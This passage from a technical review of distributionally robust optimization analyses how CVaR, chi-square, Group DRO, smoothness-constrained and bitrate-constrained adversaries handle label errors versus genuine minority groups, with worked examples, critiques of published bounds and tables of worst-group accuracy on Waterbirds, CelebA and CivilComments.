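Their upper bound depends on the number of models needed so that every other model has nearly the same loss as one of them on every possible example. Zhou and Liu point out that this number can be infinite even for simple classifiers, such as those that answer "yes" on an interval of the number line and "no" elsewhere, because any two of them disagree at some point, where their 0-1 losses differ by 1. A different measure of complexity, based on how well the losses can match random signs, gives a bound of order n^(−1/(2k*)), which is only n^(−1/4) for chi-square.

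Aigner-Horev and colleagues close most of this gap for the 0-1 loss. To come within ε of the lowest possible worst-case error with probability 1 − δ, one needs about

max(1/ε², ρ^(1/(k−1)) / ε^max(k*, 2)) · (d + log(1/δ))

examples, up to constants and logarithms. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. For chi-square at a fixed radius, the requirement grows like 1/ε², as in ordinary training, whereas the best earlier bound grew like 1/ε⁴. Halving ε therefore takes four times as much data and not sixteen. Ordinary training achieves these rates up to logarithms, which fits its equivalence to worst-case training under this loss.

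When some classifier makes no mistakes, ordinary training needs only about 1/ε examples, but chi-square robustness needs about 1/ε². Random label errors rule this case out, because no classifier can match all the wrong labels.

For chi-square with a radius ρ above 1, the required number of examples also grows in proportion to ρ. For a 4% minority, reaching the same accuracy therefore takes about 24 times as much data with the radius of 288 from Zhai and colleagues' formula as with the sufficient radius of 12.

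In all of these results, wrong labels are part of the distribution. If 4% of a data source's labels are wrong, a million examples from it will contain about 40,000 wrong labels. For the model in the thousand-example dataset, CVaR at 0.04 is 3.0 with either a thousand or a million examples. More data gives a better estimate of CVaR, but the label errors still determine its value.

### Smooth functions of the input

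An adversary that sees only the input can do better, as the earlier calculation for an infinite population suggested. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, developed a training method around this idea. They assume that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same and only the mix of inputs shifts. The worst-case risk over all input groups with a share of at least α is then

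min over η of { (1/α) · E[(E[ℓ | x] − η)₊] + η }

The formula for ordinary CVaR uses (ℓ − η)₊ where the new version uses (E[ℓ | x] − η)₊. The new version averages the loss over all possible outcomes for the same input x before applying the threshold. In the earlier gull example, with a threshold of 1, ordinary CVaR still counts the mislabelled copies, but the new version counts none of them because the average loss over all copies is only about 0.17.

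A regression problem illustrates the difference. In 15% of the data, x lies between −1 and 0 and y equals −x exactly. In the other 85%, x lies between 0 and 1 and y equals x plus a lot of random noise. The model must be a straight line through the origin, and the loss is the absolute error. Ordinary training picks the line y = x, which fits the majority and has an average loss of 1 on the minority.

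For that line at α = 0.15, we calculate that CVaR puts about 75% of its weight on majority points with large noise and 25% on the minority, while the input-only adversary puts about 60% on the minority. In Duchi and colleagues' example, only training against the input-only adversary produced a line that fits both groups reasonably well.

The difficulty is estimating the average loss for a given input. If m annotators independently label each of n images, averaging over their labels gives an error of at most order 1/√min(m, n), so more images can't make up for few labels per image. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all annotators share, such as the confusion between two kinds of snake that Volkov and colleagues found in ImageNet.

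Most datasets have one label per image, so Duchi and colleagues rewrite the problem as a search for a weighting function h(x):

E[(E[ℓ | x] − η)₊] = max over h(x) between 0 and 1 of E[h(x)(ℓ − η)]

Because an unrestricted h would bring back ordinary CVaR when every training image is different, they require h to be smooth, meaning that similar inputs must get similar weights. In the version with the best experimental results, the program finds values h_i for the n training examples that maximise

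(1/n) Σ h_i (ℓ_i − η) / s

subject to three conditions:

- no h_i is negative
- h_i and h_j differ by at most L times the distance between x_i and x_j
- the average of h_i² is at most s²

The learner then minimises (1/α) · max(V, s) + η over the model and η, where V is the maximum just found. This is the p = 2 case of a family with p between 1 and 2. When L is zero, all examples must have the same weight, which gives ordinary training. When L is infinite, the smoothness condition disappears and the adversary can again weight every example separately.

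An equivalent form of the problem shows how this dilutes label errors. Before applying the threshold, the program can move loss from one example to another, with a penalty proportional to the distance between them. If a mislabelled gull with a loss of 3.0 has 24 correctly labelled near-copies with losses of 0.05, the penalty for spreading its loss among them is small, and all 25 end up with a loss of about 0.17.

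Another version builds h from kernel functions, which are bumps centred on the training examples, and limits the overall size of h. In a simulation with 5,000 examples, increasing the number of input dimensions from 2 to 50 hurt the kernel version less than the version above, but the kernel version performed worse overall.

The theoretical guarantee for this method weakens quickly as the number of input dimensions, d, grows. The error is at most of order n^(−(p−1)/(d+1)). When p = 2 and d = 10, this bound is n^(−1/11), so halving it takes 2,048 times as much data. When d = 50, halving it takes about 2 × 10^15 times as much.

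The method did much better in simulations than the slow rate suggests. In up to 10 dimensions, it substantially outperformed both ordinary training and ordinary DRO with as few as 500 examples. In 50 dimensions, it outperformed both once there were more than 1,000. Duchi and colleagues think this is because the slow rate only limits how far the estimate can overstate the worst-case risk. The estimate understates that risk by at most about n^(−1/4), whatever the dimension.

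An overstated risk is reassuring for someone who wants a safe upper bound, but it is also what one would expect from an adversary that can still pick out individual label errors.

### Whether smoothness keeps label errors out of reach

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* accepts that smoothness reduces the statistical error, but objects that the growing uncertainty set still lets the reweighting pick out mislabelled and hard majority examples. The paper makes this objection in its discussion of related work without proving it, and its experiments don't include the method.

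For random errors and a fixed L, the objection about mislabelled examples fails once there is enough data. The adversary can give a mislabelled image a weight of 1 and a correctly labelled one a weight of 0 only if they are at least 1/L apart. In a d-dimensional unit cube, it can therefore set the weight separately in roughly L^d regions, however large the number of examples n is. With d = 2 and L = 10, there are about 100 regions. With 1,000 examples, each region contains about 10 images, and some regions will by chance have two or three wrong labels. With 100,000 examples, each region contains about 1,000 images, and its share of wrong labels will usually be within about a percentage point of the overall rate of 4%, so the adversary gains almost nothing by looking for label errors.

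However, "enough data" can be more than anyone could collect. With d = 50 and the same L there are 10^50 regions, so each training image has a region to itself, and each new image gives the adversary another place to put its weight. The objection is therefore correct that the uncertainty set grows with the data over any realistic range of n. A hundredfold increase in n cuts the distance to the nearest neighbour by a factor of ten in 2 dimensions but by only 9% in 50. Measuring distance in a small number of meaningful features would help, provided that mislabelled images look like correctly labelled ones in those features. If L grows with the dataset to capture sharper group boundaries, L^d must grow more slowly than n.

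The objection holds at any sample size for hard majority examples that look alike and for systematic label errors on recognisable kinds of image. As in the infinite-population case, averaging over similar images doesn't lower the loss on these examples.

An input-only adversary can also miss a group that deserves protection if another group has the same inputs but different correct labels, as in the earlier example of the two dialects. Duchi and colleagues handle such hidden differences by adding to h a second term that need not be smooth but whose size is at most δ. As δ grows, the method turns back into ordinary DRO, and the adversary can again single out individual label errors.

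### Excess risk

Suppose now that the worst-case risk is known exactly. The model that minimises it can still be a poor one. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* measures this with the excess risk, which it also calls pessimism. Write R(h, w) for the risk of model h under weighting w, and ĥ for the trained model. Then

excess risk = max over allowed w of | R(ĥ, w) − min over h of R(h, w) |

For each weighting, this compares the trained model with the best model for that weighting, and then takes the largest gap. (Some papers, including those by Zhou and Liu and by Aigner-Horev and colleagues, use "excess risk" for a different gap, between the worst-case risk of the trained model and the lowest achievable worst-case risk. That gap shrinks with more data.)

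The paper's own formula is written for CVaR, with w between 0 and 1 and a threshold η:

R(h, η, w) = (1/α) · E[w · (ℓ − η)] + η

The minimum is then over both h and η. If w averages α, the two terms with η cancel, leaving the risk under the weights w/α, which average 1.

The excess risk can remain no matter how much data there is. As an extreme case, suppose every image is the same gull on the ocean, and 4% of the labels are wrong at random. The model can only choose c, the probability it gives the true class. Examples with correct labels then have a loss of −log c, and those with wrong labels have a loss of −log(1 − c).

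Ordinary training picks c = 0.96. CVaR at 0.04 is −log(1 − c) when c is above one half, because the adversary puts all its weight on the wrong labels, and −log c when c is below one half. It is smallest at c = 0.5, where the model is no better than a coin toss. The minimum is at c = 0.5 for every sample in which more than 2% of the labels are wrong, so CVaR training almost certainly gives c = 0.5 with either a thousand examples or a million.

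The table shows the gap between each model's risk and the lowest possible risk, for three weightings that CVaR allows.

| Weighting | Lowest possible risk | Gap, CVaR model (c = 0.5) | Gap, ordinary model (c = 0.96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels equally | 0.168 | 0.525 | 0 |
| Correct labels only | 0 | 0.693 | 0.041 |
| Wrong labels only | 0 | 0.693 | 3.219 |

Over the full CVaR set, the useless model has the lower excess risk, because the set includes the weighting "wrong labels only" and excess risk penalizes a model for doing badly on it. Without that weighting, the ordinary model is clearly better. So excess risk measures harmful pessimism only if the allowed weightings are shifts that could matter when the model is used.

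An input-only adversary must weight all copies equally here. Training against it gives c = 0.96 and zero excess risk under that weighting, which is the hoped-for effect of restricting the adversary.

But a smaller set also lowers the excess risk simply because the maximum is taken over fewer weightings. If the set contains only the uniform weighting, ordinary training has almost no excess risk, however badly it does on the minority. Low excess risk therefore indicates protection against a shift only if the set contains that shift. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* assumes that the relevant groups are simple enough for the restricted adversary to find, and so that its smaller set still contains the shifts that matter.

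### Bounds for the bitrate-constrained adversary

The paper limits the adversary by the information needed to describe its weighting. One fixes a probability distribution π over weighting functions before seeing the data, and the adversary may then use any distribution whose KL divergence from π is at most γ. If π is uniform over K weightings, choosing just one of them requires a divergence of log K. This is about 1.4 for one of the four Waterbirds groups and about 302 for one of the roughly 10^131 sets of 56 training images, so setting γ to 10 would rule out nearly all of those sets.

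Three theorems describe the effect of γ, but γ means something different in each. In the table, M is the largest possible loss.

| Version of the adversary | Meaning of γ | Bound that improves with data or training | Bound on excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | KL divergence from π | statistical error, about (M/α)√((γ + model complexity)/n) | none |
| Kernel functions | how slowly the kernel's eigenvalues fall, at least like j^(−2/γ) | statistical error, about (model complexity)/n | proportional to B, a limit on the size of the functions |
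| Limited VC dimension | VC dimension of the weightings, up to a constant | distance from equilibrium after T steps, about √(γ log n / T) | (M/α)(1 − n^(−γ)) |

In the general theorem, the part of the error due to the adversary is about (M/α)√(γ/(2n)). With γ = 10, the square root is 0.032 for 5,000 examples and 0.0032 for 500,000. The model complexity term in the bound, as printed, contains (d + 1) · log(L²n/γ), where d is the number of model parameters and L limits how fast the loss changes with them. If γ is below d + 1, loosening the constraint by raising γ therefore makes the bound smaller. This oddity comes from one choice in the proof, and covering the set of models with balls of radius 1/√n appears to remove it.

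The theorem's bound is too loose to compare the two adversaries or to show that DRO needs such a constraint for a low statistical error. Singling out an arbitrary 1.2% of the data requires γ to be about 0.063n, which keeps the square root in the bound at about 0.18 however large n becomes. But for a fixed model with bounded losses, the actual error of unrestricted CVaR falls like n^(−1/2), because CVaR depends only on the distribution of the losses, which a sample estimates at this rate.

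*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* also states that low statistical error isn't enough. If the restricted adversary can still separate the mislabelled examples, the estimate may converge to the risk of a model that has memorised noise.

The kernel theorem is meant to cover both kinds of error. Its stated rate for the statistical part is about 1/n, but the appendix drops an exponent in deriving it. The condition it reaches is δ^(1+γ/2) ≥ c/√n, where c is a constant, and solving this gives δ² of order n^(−2/(2+γ)). For γ = 1, that is n^(−2/3), which is slower than 1/n.

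A more basic problem is that the excess-risk part of the theorem adds nothing for proper reweightings. The proof bounds the excess risk by M/α times the root mean square of w, which the limit B on the functions keeps small. But w/α is a proper set of weights only if w averages α, in which case the root mean square of w is at least α and the bound is at least M. Since all losses lie between 0 and M, the gap between two risks can't exceed M anyway. The bound also doesn't contain n, so it gives no reason to expect more data to help.

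The theorem for limited VC dimension describes a game in which learner and adversary take turns. Weightings that select all images brighter than some threshold, for example, have a VC dimension of 1 and can divide 4,795 images in only 4,796 ways, compared with 2^4795 for an unrestricted adversary. In general, for n examples and VC dimension γ, the number of selections K is at most of order n^γ, and the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows with log K. Going from 5,000 to 500,000 examples therefore takes only about 54% more steps, whereas the same bound would require 100 times as many if all 2^n selections were available. However, the proof needs strictly convex losses, which neural networks don't have.

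The excess-risk bound in this theorem, (M/α)(1 − n^(−γ)), gets worse with more data. With γ = 0.1, the factor 1 − n^(−γ) is 0.57 for 5,000 examples and 0.73 for 500,000, and it approaches 1 as n grows. Setting γ to 0.1 makes the bound look better than it is, because γ is a VC dimension and must be a whole number. With γ = 1, the factor is already 0.9998 for 5,000 examples.

An upper bound can rise while the excess risk stays the same or falls, so the formula doesn't show that more data makes the model more pessimistic. The bound is also too high to be informative. The proof gives M/(2α) · (1 − 1/K), which with just two possible selections is M/(4α), and this exceeds M whenever α is below one quarter.

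The proof also assumes that at equilibrium the adversary spreads its probability evenly over all possible selections. The paper gives no argument for this assumption, which is generally false. If the adversary can choose between the minority and the easy examples, it will put all its probability on the minority unless training has equalized the two losses.

The theorems support a smaller statistical error bound and, for convex losses, faster convergence, but they don't prove that a tighter constraint makes the trained model less pessimistic. The gull example shows that a tighter constraint can have this effect if the adversary cannot separate wrong labels from correct ones. A general proof would have to limit how much weight the allowed functions can put on wrong labels, and none of the three theorems makes assumptions about label errors.

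## Restricting which examples the adversary can single out

An f-divergence ball limits how much weight the adversary can move, but not which examples receive it. One remedy is to tie the weights of different examples together, so the adversary must raise or lower them as a set.

Suppose that, of the same thousand training examples, only the 40 minority examples have a forest background. If the adversary can weight examples only by background, its choice depends on the average loss of each group. That average is 1.5 for the minority and 0.277 for the other 960 examples, which include all 40 label errors. The adversary therefore favours the minority, even though each label error has twice the loss of a minority example. The errors contribute only 0.125 to the average of the 960. If the loss on each error rose from 3.0 to 6.9, that average would still be 0.44.

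The same uncertainty sets now produce very different weights. CVaR at α = 0.04 now puts all the weight on the minority, whereas it put all of it on the errors when each example could be weighted separately. Under chi-square at ρ = 0.5, the minority's share of the weight rises from 11% to 24%, and the errors' share falls from 21% to 3%.

The table lists several ways to tie weights together, roughly from tightest to loosest, though a bitrate limit can be as tight or as loose as its user wants.

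| Restriction | What the adversary sees | What it can output | What one must know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known groups | the average loss of each group | one weight per group | the group of every training example |
| Clusters or topics | the average loss of each cluster | one weight per cluster | features in which the clusters match the groups |
| Inferred groups | the average loss of each predicted group | one weight per predicted group | some group labels, or a rule for finding groups |
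| Learned adversary | an example's features, often with its label | any weighting its model can represent | a suitable form for that model |
| Bitrate limit | an example's features and label | weightings with a short description | that the groups are simple, and how strict to be |

### Known groups

Group DRO is the standard method for known groups. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, write its uncertainty set as all mixtures of the form

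Q = β₁P₁ + … + β_mP_m

where P_g is the distribution of examples within group g, and the β_g are non-negative and sum to 1. The worst mixture puts everything on one group, so the learner minimises the highest group risk. With the four groups of Waterbirds, the adversary has only three numbers to choose, because the fourth follows from the other three. With one weight per image it would have 4,794.

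The weights change gradually during training. Each time the program draws an example from group g, it multiplies β_g by exp(step size × loss) and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. If two groups have average losses of 1.5 and 0.277 and the step size is 0.01, then after 300 draws from each, the ratio of the higher-loss group's weight to the other's has grown by a factor of about 39.

Hu and colleagues' method, which assigns one weight to each category, also uses a radius to limit how far the weights can shift, whereas Group DRO lets the group proportions shift without limit. Unlimited shifts between groups are less dangerous than a large uncertainty set over single examples, because even if one group gets all the weight, that weight is spread evenly over its members, mislabelled or not.

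In the forest example, the background alone identified the minority. In Waterbirds the groups also depend on the recorded label, so majority images with flipped labels join the minority. If all 40 label errors join it, the combined group has 80 members and an average loss of 2.25, and half the weight Group DRO gives the group goes to errors.

That is still better than CVaR at 0.04, which gave the minority nothing. But Group DRO's accuracy fell steeply in the noise tests that Jo and colleagues published in 2026. They expect the same weakness in methods that estimate the groups and then train with Group DRO. They also confined the noise to minority groups, and concluded that correcting an image's label from its neighbours can become unreliable there.

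Waterbirds also has label errors. *MaskTune* (2022) reports that some landbirds were labelled as waterbirds because their species names are similar. Jo, Kim and Chae identify the species as the Western Wood-Pewee, the Eastern Towhee and the Western Meadowlark. All three names contain the letters "tern", and terns are waterbirds, so a careless text search may have caused the mistake. Correcting these labels raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 94.1%. Some of the gain probably comes from the test set, where classifying a meadowlark as a landbird had counted as an error.

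*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses Group DRO with known groups and arbitrary label noise. It considers a single neuron, which applies a fixed function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Under assumptions about the inputs, the paper's algorithm finds a neuron with a bounded loss under the group weighting that is worst for the best neuron. The bound is a constant times the best neuron's loss on its worst group, plus a small error. The constant in the proof is above 19,000 even with every problem parameter in it set to 1, although the paper doesn't try to optimise it. No efficient algorithm can bring the constant down to 1 in this setting, even with only one group.

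Good group labels can also make it safe to weight individual examples. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) chooses weights that improve performance on a carefully labelled set with known groups, instead of giving more weight to examples with high loss. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels in the held-out data were corrupted, and corrupted minority examples received weights close to zero.

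### Shifts within a known group

Group DRO assumes that the images within each group have the same distribution in training and in use. This may well be false for waterbirds on land, since the sample has only 56 of them. Jo, Kim and Chae therefore use a hierarchical uncertainty set. The adversary chooses the group weights and can also move each example's features, but not its label, by a distance of up to ε/√n_g, where n_g is the size of the group. The features of a waterbird on land can therefore move about eight times as far as those of a landbird on land, whose group has 3,498 examples.

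In each training step, the program draws an image and moves its last-layer features in the direction that raises the loss, up to the allowed distance. It then updates the group's weight and the model. To test the method, Jo, Kim and Chae made the minority group differ between the training and test sets. In Waterbirds, for example, the training minority contained only waterfowl such as mallards, while the test minority contained only seabirds such as gulls. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

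| Test | Group DRO | Hierarchical set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, original | 90.6% | 90.8% |
| Waterbirds, corrected labels | 94.1% | 95.1% |
| Waterbirds, minority of new species | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| CelebA, original | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| CelebA, blond men wear glasses only in the test | 59.8% | 72.1% |
| Coloured MNIST, original | 73.1% | 73.6% |
| Coloured MNIST, minority digits rotated in the test | 65.9% | 71.8% |

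The gains are small when the minority stays the same and largest for blond men with glasses, where Group DRO scores 59.8%. That score shows that a guarantee over known groups covers little if the group changes.

The extra level doesn't let the adversary single out label errors again, since all examples in a group keep the same weight. It raises their losses, but with two classes and the logarithmic loss, the increase is at most the allowed distance times a constant that depends on the final layer. The extra level doesn't protect against label errors either, as the hierarchical method lost 4.3 points on Waterbirds because of the three mislabelled species, while Group DRO lost 3.5.

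Other recent work uses similar sets. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) finds the worst distribution near each group and then the worst weighting of the groups. *TPO* (2026) trains language models on preferences between answers, using a three-level set that separately limits shifts in the groups, the prompts and the preferences. The limit on preferences matters most for label errors, because it controls how much the adversary can change how the answers to a prompt are judged.

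### Groups found by another model

Labelling the group of every training example is expensive, and some examples don't fit into one group. A Waterbirds background, for instance, can show both land and water. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) introduces PG-DRO to handle this. It uses a small set of images with group labels to train a classifier that recognises the background. An image with a 70% chance of showing water then contributes 0.7 of its loss to the water group and 0.3 to the land group, and the rest of Group DRO is unchanged.

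On CelebA, PG-DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.4% with 988 group-labelled images, while Group DRO reached 88.7% with group labels for all 182,637 training and validation images.

Clustering can remove the need for group labels in training. Two methods, George and BPA, train a model, cluster its features, and give each cluster one weight. They rely on the observation that images with the same background or a similar attribute often have similar features. In text data, the clusters could be topics. If a mislabelled gull is in a cluster with other gulls, its high loss is averaged with theirs. But if the method clusters each recorded class separately, gulls labelled "landbird" could form their own cluster.

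Another method, EIIL, looks for the split of the data in which the relation between features and labels differs most between the parts. This can reveal a misleading background, but wrong labels also disturb the relation, so mislabelled examples may be grouped with the minority. The table gives worst-group accuracies. The results for George and BPA come from *Bitrate-Constrained DRO*, and the others come from Ghosal and Li.

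| Method | Where the groups come from | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | no groups | 75.9% | 64.4% |
| George | clusters of features | 77.3% | 64.9% |
| BPA | clusters of features, adjusted for size | 85.2% | 81.7% |
| EIIL | the least stable division | 78.7% | 83.3% |
| SSA | predictions from a few group labels | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| PG-DRO | probabilities from a few group labels | 91.0% | 90.0% |
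| Group DRO | labels for every example | 90.7% | 88.7% |

On these datasets, a few group labels therefore work almost as well as a full set, while the results of methods without group labels vary widely. Conditions are often worse in practice. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several correction methods on small datasets with very few minority examples. To find groups automatically, they clustered maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. This clustering worked poorly when the features were complex or the groups were very unequal in size, which is also when a minority most needs protection.

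### Simple groups and short descriptions

A learned adversary is a second model that takes an example's features and outputs a weight, so it needs no list of groups. The learner and the adversary train against each other. The adversary's form determines which examples it can separate. A rule with one brightness threshold can separate only bright images from dark ones, but a large network can memorise a different weight for every image.

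*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* restricts this second model on the assumption that every relevant group is simple, meaning that a function with a short description can pick out exactly its members. "Waterbird on land" is simple if the features show the background clearly, but an arbitrary list of 56 images is not.

One reason to expect neglected groups to be simple is that neural networks tend to learn simple features that classify most of the data correctly, such as the background in Waterbirds. Such a feature misleads the network on examples where it does not match the label, and this mismatch is simple too.

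As explained earlier, the adversary chooses a distribution δ over weighting functions that must stay close to a fixed prior π:

KL(δ‖π) ≤ γ

A linear adversary makes the idea concrete. It multiplies an example's features by a list of coefficients θ and turns the result into a weight between 0 and 1. Let the prior π be proportional to exp(−‖θ‖²), which favours small coefficients, and let δ be the same bell-shaped distribution centred on the adversary's chosen coefficients θ_w. The divergence is then

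KL(δ‖π) = ‖θ_w‖²

so limiting the bitrate is the same as limiting the sum of the squared coefficients.

Suppose a constant term keeps most weights at 0.1 and the adversary raises 40 of them to 0.9. Each weight is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), so each of the 40 scores has to rise by 4.4. If the 40 examples share a feature of size 1 that the others lack, the adversary needs only one coefficient of 4.4, with a penalty of 4.4² ≈ 19. If each example instead has only its own separate feature of size 1, the adversary needs 40 such coefficients, and the penalty is about 770. The penalty is even larger, about 1,900, if the examples share a weakly visible feature of size 0.1, because the coefficient then has to be 44.

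Unlike an f-divergence, the linear penalty is smaller when the adversary upweights examples that share a clearly visible feature than when it upweights an arbitrary list of examples, as long as the features represent what the group's members have in common.

### The two adversaries and the training loop

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* tests two kinds of adversary. Both use the features from the last layer of the learner's network and have separate coefficients for each recorded label. The use of last-layer features is based on earlier findings that retraining only a network's final prediction layer is often enough to make it robust to such shifts.

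The linear version is the one just described, with a penalty on the squared coefficients. The other version is an information bottleneck, in which a small network turns the features into a short, noisy code and an output layer turns the code into a weight. Its penalty is the KL divergence of the code from standard normal noise, so the penalty is zero for a code that carries no information about the image.

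Both adversaries maximise

average of w · (ℓ − η) − penalty

where η is a threshold. The adversary gains by raising the weight of examples with a loss above η and lowering the weight of the rest. In the forest example, with η = 1, the average value of ℓ − η is 0.5 for the minority and −0.72 for everything else, so an adversary that can weight only by background selects the minority.

Each round of training goes as follows:

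1. The program draws a small batch of training examples and computes their features and losses.
2. The current adversary assigns each example a weight between 0 and 1.
3. The learner takes a step to reduce the weighted loss.
4. The adversary takes a step to increase its own objective, without changing the learner's features.

The threshold is set so that a fixed 5% of the examples lie above it for Waterbirds and CelebA, and 10% for CivilComments. With neural networks, this loop is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

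The bottleneck penalty also differs from the other penalty in a way that matters for label errors, because it is an average over examples and each example's term depends only on its own code. Suppose the network could give every training image any code. If 40 of the 1,000 examples got a code with a mean of 3 and unit variance, and the rest got pure noise, the penalty would be 0.04 × 3²/2 = 0.18, whichever 40 they were. For images with the same recorded label, the best code would depend only on the loss, and weight would again never fall as loss rises. The penalty alone therefore doesn't separate a minority from label errors. Any separation has to come from the small network in front of the code, which can't easily give similar features very different codes.

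### Results without added noise

The table gives worst-group accuracy from the main comparison in *Bitrate-Constrained DRO*. RWY is a baseline that gives both classes the same total weight.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.0% | 46.9% | 57.2% |
| CVaR | 75.5% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| RWY | 85.8% | 80.4% | 67.7% |
| Bottleneck adversary | 86.3% | 80.9% | 68.7% |
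| Linear adversary | 86.4% | 80.4% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.1% | 88.4% | 70.0% |

The constrained adversaries close about 70% of the gap between CVaR and Group DRO on Waterbirds, up to 68% on CelebA and up to 89% on CivilComments. This supports the idea that CVaR's freedom to weight single examples hurt its performance.

But RWY does almost as well without any adversary. On Waterbirds, it raises the share of weight on waterbirds on land only from 1.2% to 2.5%, yet it scores within 0.6 points of the constrained methods. Their advantage over RWY is about a point on CivilComments and at most half a point on CelebA. So these accuracies alone are weak evidence that the method has to find the hidden groups.

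The examples that receive the most weight provide more direct evidence. For the top 10% by weight, precision is the share of these examples that belong to the minority, and recall is the share of the minority that is among them. The constrained adversary had much higher precision than CVaR. Late in training, it also had higher precision than Just Train Twice, with similar recall. Precision on Waterbirds can't exceed about 50%, because the top 10% is about 480 images and the two minority groups together have only 240.

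The results depend heavily on the strength of the constraint. When the penalty on the bottleneck was weaker, precision and recall fell nearly to the level of CVaR. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA improved only when the constraint was strong. The best penalty also varies by dataset, and the one chosen for Waterbirds was 20 times the one chosen for satellite images. The constraint can be too strong, because an extremely large penalty makes all the weights equal, which is ordinary training.

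### Whether label errors are hard to describe

The method's protection against label errors assumes that no simple function picks them out. This is plausible for random errors, but a simple function may pick out systematic ones. If 40 mislabelled X-rays share a hospital's visible marker, the linear adversary needs about 19 to single them out, the same as for a minority group with an equally clear feature. The mislabelled species in Waterbirds could also be simple to pick out, if the features represent plumage well. The noise experiments described earlier used only random errors, so they don't test the method on systematic ones.

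Even random errors may be easier to find than the premise suggests, because the adversary receives both the recorded label and the learner's features, which together are enough to compute the loss. With two classes, the learner's prediction is a linear function of its last-layer features, so the linear adversary can use the same coefficients, with their sign depending on the recorded label. Each example's weight is then one minus the probability that the learner assigns to its recorded label.

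In the thousand-example dataset, this copy gives a label error a weight of 0.95, a minority example 0.78, a hard example 0.63 and an easy one 0.10. Label errors hold 20% of the total weight and minority examples 16%. The adversary can upweight the errors without memorising anything because it uses the direction in which the learner already separates waterbirds from landbirds, and a gull labelled "landbird" is on the wrong side.

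The network used for Waterbirds has 2,048 last-layer features, and only 1,113 training images have the label "waterbird". If the feature vectors of these images are linearly independent, the penalty is the only limit on how the linear adversary can weight them. Without it, some choice of coefficients would give the images any combination of weights between 0 and 1.

This is an inference from how the method is built, and the experiments suggest the opposite. In the noise experiments, the adversary gave no extra weight to flipped labels on synthetic data, and its learner did better than the alternatives on photographs. With a stronger bottleneck penalty, the adversary also picked out more minority images in the original data.

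The two could be compatible. No weight can exceed 1, so a label error can no longer receive vastly more weight than a minority example, as it did under CVaR. A penalty that keeps the coefficients small brings the weights even closer together. Accuracy under noise could therefore improve because the adversary favours the errors less, even if it doesn't ignore them. Measuring what share of the most heavily weighted images have flipped labels would settle the question for real photographs, but the published precision and recall count only minority examples.

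### Tuning without group labels

The constrained method doesn't need group labels for training, but its best results depend on having them for validation. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* varied the fraction of minority validation examples with known groups and used those labels to choose the method's settings. When no groups were known, it chose the settings by average accuracy. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

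| Known group labels | Waterbirds, bottleneck | Waterbirds, linear | CelebA, bottleneck | CelebA, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 68.9% | 52.4% | 55.8% |
| 2% | 77.6% | 75.2% | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| 5% | 76.1% | 79.4% | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| 10% | 84.9% | 86.1% | 79.9% | 80.4% |

Without group labels, both versions do slightly worse on Waterbirds than ordinary training, which scores 71.0% in the main comparison. They still beat CVaR tuned the same way, by about 5 points on Waterbirds and about 20 on CelebA. So restricting the adversary helps even without group labels, but much of the method's success comes from choosing the right restriction.

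In these tests, a small amount of group information makes a large difference. But 2% of the 182 blond men in CelebA's validation set is only about four people. One more correct answer changes the measured accuracy for that group by 25 points, so the choice of settings could easily depend on luck. Delzer and Bender found that choosing models and settings becomes unreliable when minority examples are this scarce in validation data. A user with no group labels also has to choose the strength of the constraint, and choosing by average accuracy tends to favour models that neglect the minority.

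### Minorities without a simple feature

Some minority groups are defined by combinations of simple features. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* tests models on 72 finer groups in CivilComments. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.0% on these groups, because it had trained only on the broader ones. Models trained against the bottleneck and linear adversaries did almost as well without knowing the groups, reaching 62.9% and 62.5%.

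Other minorities have no common feature that the adversary can use. For example, 40 patients may have the same rare disease but each have different symptoms. For the linear adversary, they are like 40 unrelated label errors, and singling them out incurs a penalty of about 770 instead of 19. A penalty strict enough to stop it from picking out random errors would also leave these patients with roughly the same weight as in ordinary training, though the disease is real and will appear in future data.

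Results on less structured shifts are consistent with this. On the satellite images and tissue slides where CVaR did worse than ordinary training, the linear adversary's average accuracy was 53.1% and 71.2% respectively, within a percentage point of ordinary training on both. Restricting the adversary avoided most of CVaR's loss in accuracy but gave no clear improvement over ordinary training.

Whether a group is simple also depends on the learner. The adversary works with the learner's last-layer features, so it can't single out a group if those features leave out what its members share, even when the group is obvious to a person. For example, a doctor may notice that a set of X-rays came from a portable scanner, but if the network's last layer doesn't distinguish these images from the others, the adversary can't weight them as a group.

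## Discounting examples that may be wrong

A restricted adversary can protect only a minority whose members share a feature that the model represents. Another remedy lets the adversary weight individual examples, but first discounts those that may be mislabelled. The idea of discounting them comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates from contaminated data. Robust statistics lowers the weight of an outlier because the data may be corrupt, whereas DRO raises it because future data may contain more examples like it.

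### Corrupt data and changing data

The numbers 99, 100, 100, 101 and 1,000 have a mean of 280 and a median of 100. If they are five measurements of the same table in centimetres, the last one is a mistake and the median is the better estimate. But if they are an insurer's yearly claims, the 1,000 may come from a real flood, and an insurer that plans for 100 a year may go bankrupt. We can't tell which case we are in from the numbers alone.

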